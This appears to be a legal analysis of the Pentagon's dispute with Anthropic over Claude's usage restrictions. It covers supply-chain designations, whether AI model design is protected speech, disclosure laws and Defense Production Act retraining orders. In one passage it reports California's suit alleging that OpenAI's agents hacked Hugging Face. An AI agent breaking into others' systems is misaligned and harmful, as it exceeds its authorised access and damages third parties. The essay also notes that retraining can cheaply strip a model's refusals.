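The Department can almost certainly ask a developer to drop a restriction from the military version, and the developer can refuse and lose the sale. *Rust* governs that demand, and Claude Gov shows that a separate version is feasible. Removing the two contractual bans would not even have required new training.

A threat of something worse than a lost sale is harder to judge because the courts disagree about what the Department may do to a company that refuses. The Washington majority reads section 4713 to allow a designation based on a company's restrictions, which probably makes a warning of designation lawful too. Under Lin's reading of section 3252, however, Hegseth was threatening to use a power he did not have.

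A demand to drop the restriction for all customers is probably unlawful too, though less clearly so. The 2013 decision would help the developer most, because the government would be using a contract to control a product it was not buying. But the developer would have a constitutional right to assert only if the restriction, or the way it designs the model, counts as expression. Otherwise it would have to argue that no statute lets officials use their buying power this way. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic failed for lack of such authority. The government's best reply would be that it needs the change in the version it buys and that the developer has chosen to make only one version.

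The law is clearest when the government demands that a developer stop criticizing the policy. The government cannot require a developer to stay silent about public affairs as a condition of selling it software, and the 2013 decision would also bar it from requiring the developer to publicly endorse "all lawful uses". *Vullo* would lead to the same result if an official threatened a penalty instead of writing the demand into a contract.

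The government can still protect secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing to the agency before publication, and made him give up the profits from a book he had published without review. An agency could similarly bar a developer from revealing classified uses of its model, and perhaps draft contract language, but it could not use that power to ban the developer from discussing military AI in general.

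The law is firm here, but the facts may be hard to prove. An official who wants a company to keep quiet is unlikely to write that demand into a contract, and may only remark that the company's next interview could affect the negotiations. A court would then have to decide what the official meant from his tone, his authority and how the company reacted, much as the Supreme Court did with the notices in Rhode Island.

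## Is the design of an AI model protected speech?

If the government used a contract to make a developer drop a restriction for all its customers, the developer's best constitutional objection would be that designing a model is a form of speech. US courts have not settled whether it is. Judge Lin's August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California protects what Anthropic said about Claude, in public and to the Department, but left open the company's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. Deciding them might have required her to say whether a refusal trained into a model expresses a point of view, though Amodei's essay and interviews could also have supported those claims.

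The gap matters most to a developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests and never explains why. That developer has made no statement for an official to punish, so Lin's ruling is of little use to it unless the refusals themselves are speech.

### The case for treating design as speech

Developers make value judgments when they train a model, and a company that weighed helpfulness against harm differently from Anthropic would produce a different model. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the values trained into Claude as evidence that Anthropic manipulates its product, but those values are equally good evidence that Anthropic uses Claude to express something.

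The most useful precedent for developers is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it decides which posts to show in its main feed, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not change that selection to suit its own idea of balance. A developer can argue that it makes the same kind of choice when it trains a model not to write racist jokes.

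Developers make design choices through software, which courts have sometimes treated as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the government required an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel held that the source code expressed scientific ideas and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion is not binding precedent. The panel's reasoning also depended on programmers reading source code to exchange ideas, whereas nobody writes a model's weights by hand or reads them for their ideas.

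Finally, the state cannot force anyone to create expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make Lorie Smith, a web designer, create wedding websites for same-sex couples. By the same logic, officials could not order a developer to train a model that writes what the developer objects to. But Colorado had agreed that Smith's websites would be expressive, and the government might not concede that about a language model.

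### Answers that nobody wrote

Every post in *Moody* had a human author, and the platforms had written rules about which posts they would accept, but a chatbot's answer may surprise both its developer and its user. Justice Barrett raised a similar problem in her separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool determines what counts as hateful.

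Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother had sued the company over a chatbot she said caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's output was expressive content like music or games, according to Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk*. Conway let most of the claims proceed. Futurism quoted her as writing that the defendants "fail to articulate" why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case has reportedly settled, so no appeals court will review her ruling.

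In her ruling, Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to a report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. Even so, AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that the ruling "misses the mark". *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, called her analysis "cursory", and FIRE filed a brief arguing that she had broken with a long tradition.

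Video games are a good comparison for the critics. No designer scripts every move a player will see, yet the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that the First Amendment protects the games. A deliberate refusal is also easier to defend as expression than an ordinary answer, because the developer decided on it beforehand and may have written down the reason. Conway's doubts are therefore weaker for a published rule that a model will not write propaganda, and stronger for an accidental refusal like those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered, because an unforeseen error doesn't convey anyone's message.

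Users' rights are of limited help to a developer defending its restrictions, because a user who wants an answer gains nothing from the model's refusal to give one. In Anthropic's dispute, the user was the Department, which wanted fewer limits. The company would need its own right not to provide the answer.

### Refusing to write and refusing to fire

Even if a developer has a free speech right in the design of its model, it would have trouble extending that right to a weapon. A language model may produce text both when it writes a speech and when it directs a drone, but the text that directs a drone is a command to a machine, and nobody reads it to learn what the developer thinks.

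The federal appeals court in New York drew a similar line in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000). Vartuli's company sold a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and its advertising urged them to follow the signals without second-guessing. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect signals sold for that use, because they were meant to trigger trades without anyone exercising judgment. The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the same court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the code did.

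A target selected by Claude and passed directly to a missile is much closer to Vartuli's trading signals than to Smith's websites. A developer could reply that refusing to take part in killing is a moral statement, but the government has more freedom to regulate expressive conduct than words. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government had an important reason, unrelated to his message, to protect the cards. The Department could make the same argument about its need for weapons that work, provided it did not choose its measures to suppress the developer's views.

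Surveillance is harder to classify. If a model reads a person's messages and writes a report for a human analyst, a developer could plausibly compare the job to ghostwriting. The comparison is much weaker if the model only scores millions of phone records and flags some for automatic collection.

Anthropic faced a further difficulty because both disputed bans were only contract terms. A contract is written in words, but a promise not to use a product in a certain way is ordinarily a business term, like a clause against reselling it. Treating design as speech would therefore give the most protection to refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude, such as those about biological weapons, and the least to the two disputed bans. Anthropic had a stronger argument when it relied on its public statements.

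### The same argument against required safeguards

If refusals are expression and a state therefore may not order a developer to remove one, the developer can also object when a state orders it to add one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made that argument against Colorado in April 2026.

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI called the development of a model an "expressive act" and relied on *Moody* and *303 Creative*. Baker Botts reported that xAI said the law would compel changes to the training, fine-tuning, system prompts and outputs of its model Grok. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), xAI accused the state of forcing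 developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems".

The strength of that claim depends on what Grok is doing. A law that dictated how a chatbot discusses race would interfere with expression in the way xAI described, but a law about rejecting job applicants mostly regulates decisions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring hardly becomes a regulation of speech because it may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. An AI system that screens out applicants by race would be in much the same position as the sign. But a developer of a general-purpose model can fairly answer that it may be unable to change how the model ranks applicants without also changing how the model talks.

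The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, less than two months after Hegseth designated Anthropic. The Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, objecting that Colorado both compelled discrimination and allowed it in the name of diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). With this argument, the government could oppose a state's influence over model design without claiming that design is speech, a claim that would have been awkward to make while defending the designation.

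No judge has ruled on xAI's theory in the Colorado case. Both sides and the Justice Department asked the court to suspend the deadlines because the legislature might change the law. A magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties until 14 days after a decision on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The state repealed the law on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

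The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. EPIC, a privacy group, says it drops many of the provisions xAI attacked, which may make some or all of the claims moot, but LawFuel notes that the pause on enforcement also covers the new law. Colorado's Attorney General set an October 26 hearing on the detailed rules (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Once the state adopts its rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction or amend its complaint. McDermott expects both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law (*Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*).

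xAI has also sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people. The law carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI called it a content-based restriction on speech, but it filed suit nearly three months after the law was signed and only days before it took effect. On September 4 a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because of that delay and the lack of irreparable harm, AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, and the company has appealed.

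A speech defence would be weaker still where a developer's agents have broken into someone's computers. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards led to the July attack in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could argue that its training choices are expressive, but a break-in is conduct whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August that when an AI agent gains access to a computer, federal hacking law treats a person as the one gaining access (Masnick 2026, *Ninth Circuit*). A rule requiring a developer to contain its agents would apply regardless of the opinions those agents expressed.

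### When a law requires disclosure

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a model, but it does not tell them how to build one. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline, arguing that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague.

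The outcome may depend on which of three tests the courts apply. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes them as follows.

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
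| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Laws rarely survive the first test but usually survive the last, which comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer. His newspaper advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about his own services.

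The Court made the *Zauderer* test harder to use in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." Since then, companies have argued that a required statement can be accurate and still too controversial for lenient review.

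The Ninth Circuit has sometimes agreed. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a law that made online services report on risks to children, reasoning that the law required them to "opine on" harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts have even struck down warnings about cancer risks from acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Yet in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about mobile phone radiation, even though there was some scientific disagreement about that too.

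On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's AI training disclosure law. In his ruling, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the law probably regulates commercial speech because it helps the public choose between models. A customer may, for example, want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI had argued that California was trying to influence Grok's viewpoints by targeting its training data. Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support that, and noted that the language about bias came from a labour group that backed the bill.

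Bernal chose the *Central Hudson* test over *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* mainly to correct misleading advertising. Under the harder test, he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once the parties had gathered more evidence. California therefore won the motion without much assurance of keeping its law. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

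An appeals ruling could affect laws that address safety more directly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. Publishing a framework that a company already follows resembles disclosing existing moderation policies, which the Ninth Circuit suggested a state could require. Assessing whether a model might cause a catastrophe requires more judgment, and a developer could compare such an assessment to the reports on harm to children. The state's best answer is that these assessments describe the developer's own product and test results. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts where possible and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue.

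### How much protection would leave room for safety law?

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued for broad protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They relied partly on the developers' own expression but more on users' rights to receive information and to use AI in creating their own speech. On this view, a government that can dictate a model's answers can control what a large part of the public reads, even if no person wrote them. The argument's appeal is clear when an administration calls a developer "woke" and bans its product.

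In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argued that a model able to say almost anything does not communicate its developer's message. He also feared that full constitutional protection would stop legislatures from preventing dangerous outputs. His argument would make safety laws easier to defend, but it would also deprive a developer of a free-speech defence if officials ordered it to make its model stop refusing certain requests.

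Some free speech advocates side with California over xAI on disclosure, including the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which filed a brief supporting the state. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about products circulate, partly because large companies control what the public can learn about their models. AI researchers told the same court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, as MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reported. According to a summary by S.T.O.P., an anti-surveillance group, another brief described disclosure as the "lightest touch" form of AI regulation and noted that xAI had already complied without apparent harm.

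Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology organized that brief. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer there, expects the courts to lean towards California. But he told Transformer that the case could decide whether companies may use the First Amendment to "knock that floor out" from under AI regulation (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). If the court applied strict scrutiny and struck down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk.

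Protecting design as speech would not invalidate every safety law. Courts sometimes uphold laws under demanding scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. A rule requiring models to refuse detailed instructions for making a nerve agent would probably serve an interest that judges consider strong, and it would restrict very little else. Some instructions are not protected at all. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. A general duty to stop a model from saying anything "harmful" would be much harder to defend, because officials could decide later which opinions counted as harmful.

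Litigation may limit safety laws even if the states eventually win. Rashkovich warned that repeated requests for injunctions could switch laws on and off unpredictably while models rapidly become more capable. Colorado agreed to a pause within weeks of xAI's lawsuit, without an injunction, and the legislature repealed the original law before it took effect.

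## Could the government order a developer to remove safeguards?

The designations punished Anthropic for refusing the Department's terms but could not force it to supply Claude on those terms, as a direct order might have. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth threatened to issue such an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday in favour of the designation and the government-wide ban. As a result, no court has decided whether the Act can be used to force a developer to remove a safeguard.

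The answer depends on what the order demands. It might require a developer to serve the government before other customers, supply the same model without its usage policy, or train a new model that refuses less. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that an order becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

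### What the Act allows

The Act's main power of compulsion is in 50 U.S.C. § 4511. The President can make a company fill defence orders before any others, and can require any company he considers capable of filling such an order to accept it. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.

The government regularly uses the priority power, including for software and IT services. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but presidents have made little use of it since, as James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has documented. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations did use the Act's broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits.

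Wilfully disobeying an order under § 4511 is a crime with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so the risk of prison for executives would matter more than the fine. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would risk much larger fines for contempt. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order.

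Congress renews the Act only for limited periods, and it lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A stopgap funding law changed the expiry date in the U.S. Code from September 30 to December 11, 2026. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that President Trump signed that law on September 2. The Act is therefore still in force in early December, but it will expire within days unless Congress renews it again.

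The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the few provisions of the Act that never expire, and § 4511 is not among them. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies cannot award new priority-rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place new rated orders under existing rated contracts.

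### Serving the Department first

An order to move the Department to the front of the queue has the firmest legal basis. If Anthropic were short of computing power, the Department's requests could go ahead of everyone else's. The company would struggle to argue that AI falls outside the Act altogether, because President Biden had already used the Act's information-gathering provisions to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests. (His order is no longer in force.)

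But priority would not have settled this dispute, since Anthropic was willing to sell Claude with its two bans. A Commerce Department regulation, which Rozenshtein discussed, lets a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer that will not or cannot accept the supplier's usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have said that its usage policy was one of those terms. The regulation also allows Commerce to direct otherwise, but the government would then be changing the terms of the sale as well as the order's priority.

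A developer might also argue that the government doesn't need its product. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a requirement that the President find a material scarce, critical and hard to obtain without disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires those findings only for controls on a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so an order for the Department's own copy of Claude would not need them. If it did, Hegseth's remark that he had "many other vendors to choose from" would be very damaging to the government's case.

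### The same model without the usage policy

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth most likely wanted the contract terms dropped. The government could argue that dropping them does not change the product, because Claude would have the same weights and abilities. It could then rely on the allocation power, which expressly covers the "conditions" on which a company provides services.

Anthropic could argue that it sells Claude only with the two bans, so the Department would be demanding something the company does not sell. The Commerce regulation normally lets a supplier reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Bullock did not think either side's argument was "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

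Anthropic's own conduct also supports the government's position. It had already loosened the usage policy for Claude Gov and offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions, which suggests that the policy can be separated from the model. Removing the two bans would mainly have taken away Anthropic's right to complain of a breach and its freedom to stop supplying new versions.

Anthropic's best answer is that the policy partly describes what Claude can do, just as a manufacturer's rule that its crane must not lift people partly describes the crane. In a passage quoted in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy excludes "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons, where Amodei doubted Claude's reliability, than for mass surveillance, where he worried more about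 gaps in the law. The Department could also reply that it accepts the risk. Anthropic could not rely much on the danger of lawsuits, because the Act gives companies broad protection from liability for what they do to comply with an order.

### Retraining the model to stop refusing

An order to retrain Claude looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government has a textual argument, because the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have also taken the view that companies can be made to accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, writing that if Congress had wanted that, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

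Courts may share his caution. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear wording from Congress before they accept that an old statute gives officials a vast new power. The doctrine featured in the Supreme Court's recent ruling against the administration's emergency tariffs. It may be a weaker objection here, because the Defense Production Act is explicitly a law about directing the economy.

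The government's best precedent is from March 2020, during the pandemic, when President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make the carmaker General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. But General Motors was already preparing to produce them with a medical company and did not challenge the order in court. The episode shows what the executive branch believes the Act allows, though a judge might disagree.

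A retraining order would also be harder to enforce than an order for ventilators, which an inspector can count and test against a specification. Officials would have to specify which refusals to remove, and the developer could not promise that removing them would leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. If the new model still refused some requests, a court would have to decide whether the developer had made a real effort to comply.

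The government could avoid some of this by taking a copy of the model and retraining it itself, since further training can remove many refusals at modest cost. But Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, so the government would have to argue that its power to "allocate" materials includes taking a developer's model. Ordering the developer to do the retraining would also raise the compelled-speech argument, which is hardly relevant to an order about whose requests the developer must fill first.

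Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not have to win any of these arguments if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Baker had similarly written of the Act that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage".

### Apple and the locked iPhone

The most similar earlier dispute began after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used for work, but the phone might erase its contents after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this protection and let the FBI try passcodes by computer.

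The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their existing powers. Apple asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Congress had never authorized such a demand, that the software would endanger other customers, and that forcing the company to write code was compelled speech.

The day before the hearing in March, the government told the court that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. The judge cancelled her order without ruling on Apple's objections.

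A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile refused a similar request in a drug case, writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government lost even though its demand was milder, since Apple could have opened that older phone without writing new software. It later dropped its challenge because someone had supplied the passcode.

The comparison only partly helps an AI developer. The All Writs Act fills gaps in courts' procedures, while the Defense Production Act expressly lets the President compel companies to perform contracts, so the government would start from a stronger position than it had against Apple. But the Brooklyn judge's objection could apply to a retraining order, because a power to compel performance does not clearly include a power to order a redesign of the product.

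### Supply or redesign?

Wartime production law has long overridden sellers' wishes. Disapproving of the Korean War did not entitle a copper producer in 1951 to keep its metal for civilian customers. In *Lichter v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made contractors return excessive profits from the Second World War. The Court started from Congress's undoubted power to draft soldiers and called Congress's power to equip them "no less clear and sweeping". The government can argue that if the country can send a person to fight, it can surely make a company license its software for the same war.

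That is a good answer to any claim that a company's conscience exempts it from supplying the military. But *Lichter* concerned the limits of Congress's power, and the question here is what Congress has actually authorized. Controls on copper determined who got the metal, and the government didn't ask producers to turn it into something else. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to Hegseth's threat on similar grounds, saying that Congress passed the Act to "mobilize the country's economic and industrial resources" (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*).

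The law firm Jones Walker called the threat an attempt to make a company "redesign the safety architecture of its product". That description fits a retraining order well but fits the removal of two contract terms much less well. The distinction between supply and redesign therefore protects a developer's usage policy less than it protects what the developer has trained into the model.

### If the Act does not cover the order

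A President who could not rely on the Act would need another source of power. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman feared a shortage of steel for the war and ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' managers stayed in place but had to follow the government's instructions.

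In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had it from neither. Commanding the armed forces did not entitle him to seize private property to keep production going. The Defense Production Act at the time included a procedure for acquiring property, but the government had told the Court that this procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

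Judges often use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He thought presidential power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when the President acted against its will. An order to serve the Department first would have Congress's support while the Act is in force. A retraining order would lack that support if a court adopted Baker's reading. Any seizure of the weights would be harder to defend because the requisition power expired in 1953.

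If the Act lapsed, the President would need another statute even to issue a priority order. The selective service laws include a provision that does not expire. It lets him order "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over the plant of a company that refuses, but those words fit physical goods such as shells and boots better than they fit a language model.

Judge Lin's rejection of Anthropic's claim about presidential power would not decide a case about an order to remove safeguards, because she was considering a directive about which products federal agencies could use. An order that commands a private company to make something is much closer to Truman's order seizing the steel mills.

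Even a lawful order might entitle the developer to payment, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, which would probably help a developer whose weights the government had taken. But the developer would usually have to seek the money afterwards, in the Court of Federal Claims, so the right to payment would rarely stop the order. Receiving the market price for Claude would also do little to address a company's objection to how the Department might use it.

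Customers who lost their place in the queue would probably get no compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output for a year, and a buyer lost a profitable contract. The Court held that the government had frustrated the buyer's contract without taking it.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle much of this by rewriting the Act. H.R. 7688, a bill to extend it to 2031, would let the President use the powers in § 4511 only to deal with a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August it had no Senate companion, according to the Congressional Research Service. This limit would be modest, because presidents keep dozens of national emergencies in force at once and can declare more. The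 bill would not settle whether the President may demand a redesigned product, because its new conditions concern when he may issue an order.

In March, Representative Sam Liccardo of California proposed a more direct protection, an amendment that would have barred the Department from retaliating against developers for putting safeguards on high-risk technologies (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). It failed in committee, with support split along party lines. Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, called it "out of place" in a law that usually has bipartisan support (Nextgov, *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*, 2026).

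Other proposals would give officials new powers over AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three plans, none of them law, that members of Congress had put forward by early December for a Commerce Department regulator that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards.

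These plans are meant to keep dangerous models off the market, but an official who can withhold approval can also hint that a developer should drop certain restrictions to get it. Unless Congress provided otherwise, the developer could challenge a final refusal under the APA or ask a court to compel a decision that the regulator had unreasonably delayed. Even a successful challenge might come too late, because a model can be out of date within months.

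## What do the rulings change in practice?

Judge Lin's August judgment cancelled the section 3252 designation and stopped the government-wide ban. It did not bring Claude back into Department work, because the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review the section 4713 designation, upheld that designation.

### What Lin ordered

Lin set out the remedies in a separate order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the Northern District of California case, she declared that the government had violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the APA. She vacated, or cancelled, the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's directive. She also issued a permanent injunction that forbids the government to enforce the directives.

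She sent the designation back to the Department, which could in principle try again. Under her reading of the statute, though, the Department would need evidence of something like covert sabotage, not just a better account of the same contract dispute.

The government had asked for a milder remedy called remand without vacatur, in which a court sends an unlawful decision back to the agency for correction but leaves it in force in the meantime. Judges weigh how serious the agency's errors are against the disruption that cancelling the decision would cause. In a 2012 case, the Ninth Circuit left a flawed environmental approval in place because cancelling it would have delayed a power plant and risked blackouts. Lin saw no comparable danger, because her preliminary injunction had blocked the designation and the boycott for more than five months and the government could not point to any resulting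 harm.

The type of error also affected the remedy. The D.C. Circuit had used the milder remedy for the Iranian opposition groups and for Hesai, where it found only procedural errors, so those parties stayed on the lists even though they won their cases. Lin had found that the designation violated the substantive requirements of section 3252 and that Hegseth had no authority for the boycott, and a fairer hearing could not fix either problem. A developer that wins only because it received inadequate notice may therefore remain excluded while the agency repeats the process.

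The government also objected to Lin's use of both vacatur and an injunction. It cited *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which the Supreme Court said that a court should not add an injunction where vacatur is enough. Lin replied that vacatur would not stop agencies from following Trump's directive again or prevent new acts of retaliation. The government pointed out that it had stopped the conduct, but it was still defending it in court and would not agree to a binding order against it. Lin also refused to pause her ruling, even for seven days.

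The August ruling, like the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), leaves agencies free to drop Claude by lawful means, so it does not guarantee Anthropic a customer. The August injunction also makes a small exception for the Federal Housing Finance Agency when it acts as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because Anthropic never answered the government's argument that a statute protects the agency's decisions in that role.

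### The designation that survived

| Measure | After both rulings | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive to all agencies | Agencies may not carry it out | Civilian agencies may buy Claude but do not have to |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Cancelled and enjoined | Military contractors may do other business with Anthropic |
| Section 3252 designation | Cancelled and returned to the Department | None, unless the Department makes a lawful new one or wins on appeal |
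| Section 4713 designation | In force | The Department may exclude Claude from its own purchases and from contractors' work on them |

Contractors were in much the same position in April, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

Section 4713 covers much more technology than section 3252, so Anthropic's California victory helped it very little inside the Department. The victory matters mainly in civilian agencies and in military contractors' private business.

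Michael's public statements made this division harder to see. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Breaking Defense after the March injunction that the ban still stood. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* quotes him as saying that the company is "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Department "and for the Defense Industrial Base". The section 4713 designation was in force, so this isn't evidence that he defied Lin. But the defence industrial base is a set of companies, and the designation covers only their work for the Department. A contractor's compliance officer could easily read the statement more broadly.

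After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome also suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that stopped would give Hegseth much of what he sought with his boycott, even though no order required it. Stopping might still make sense for a firm that cannot easily separate its military work from the rest.

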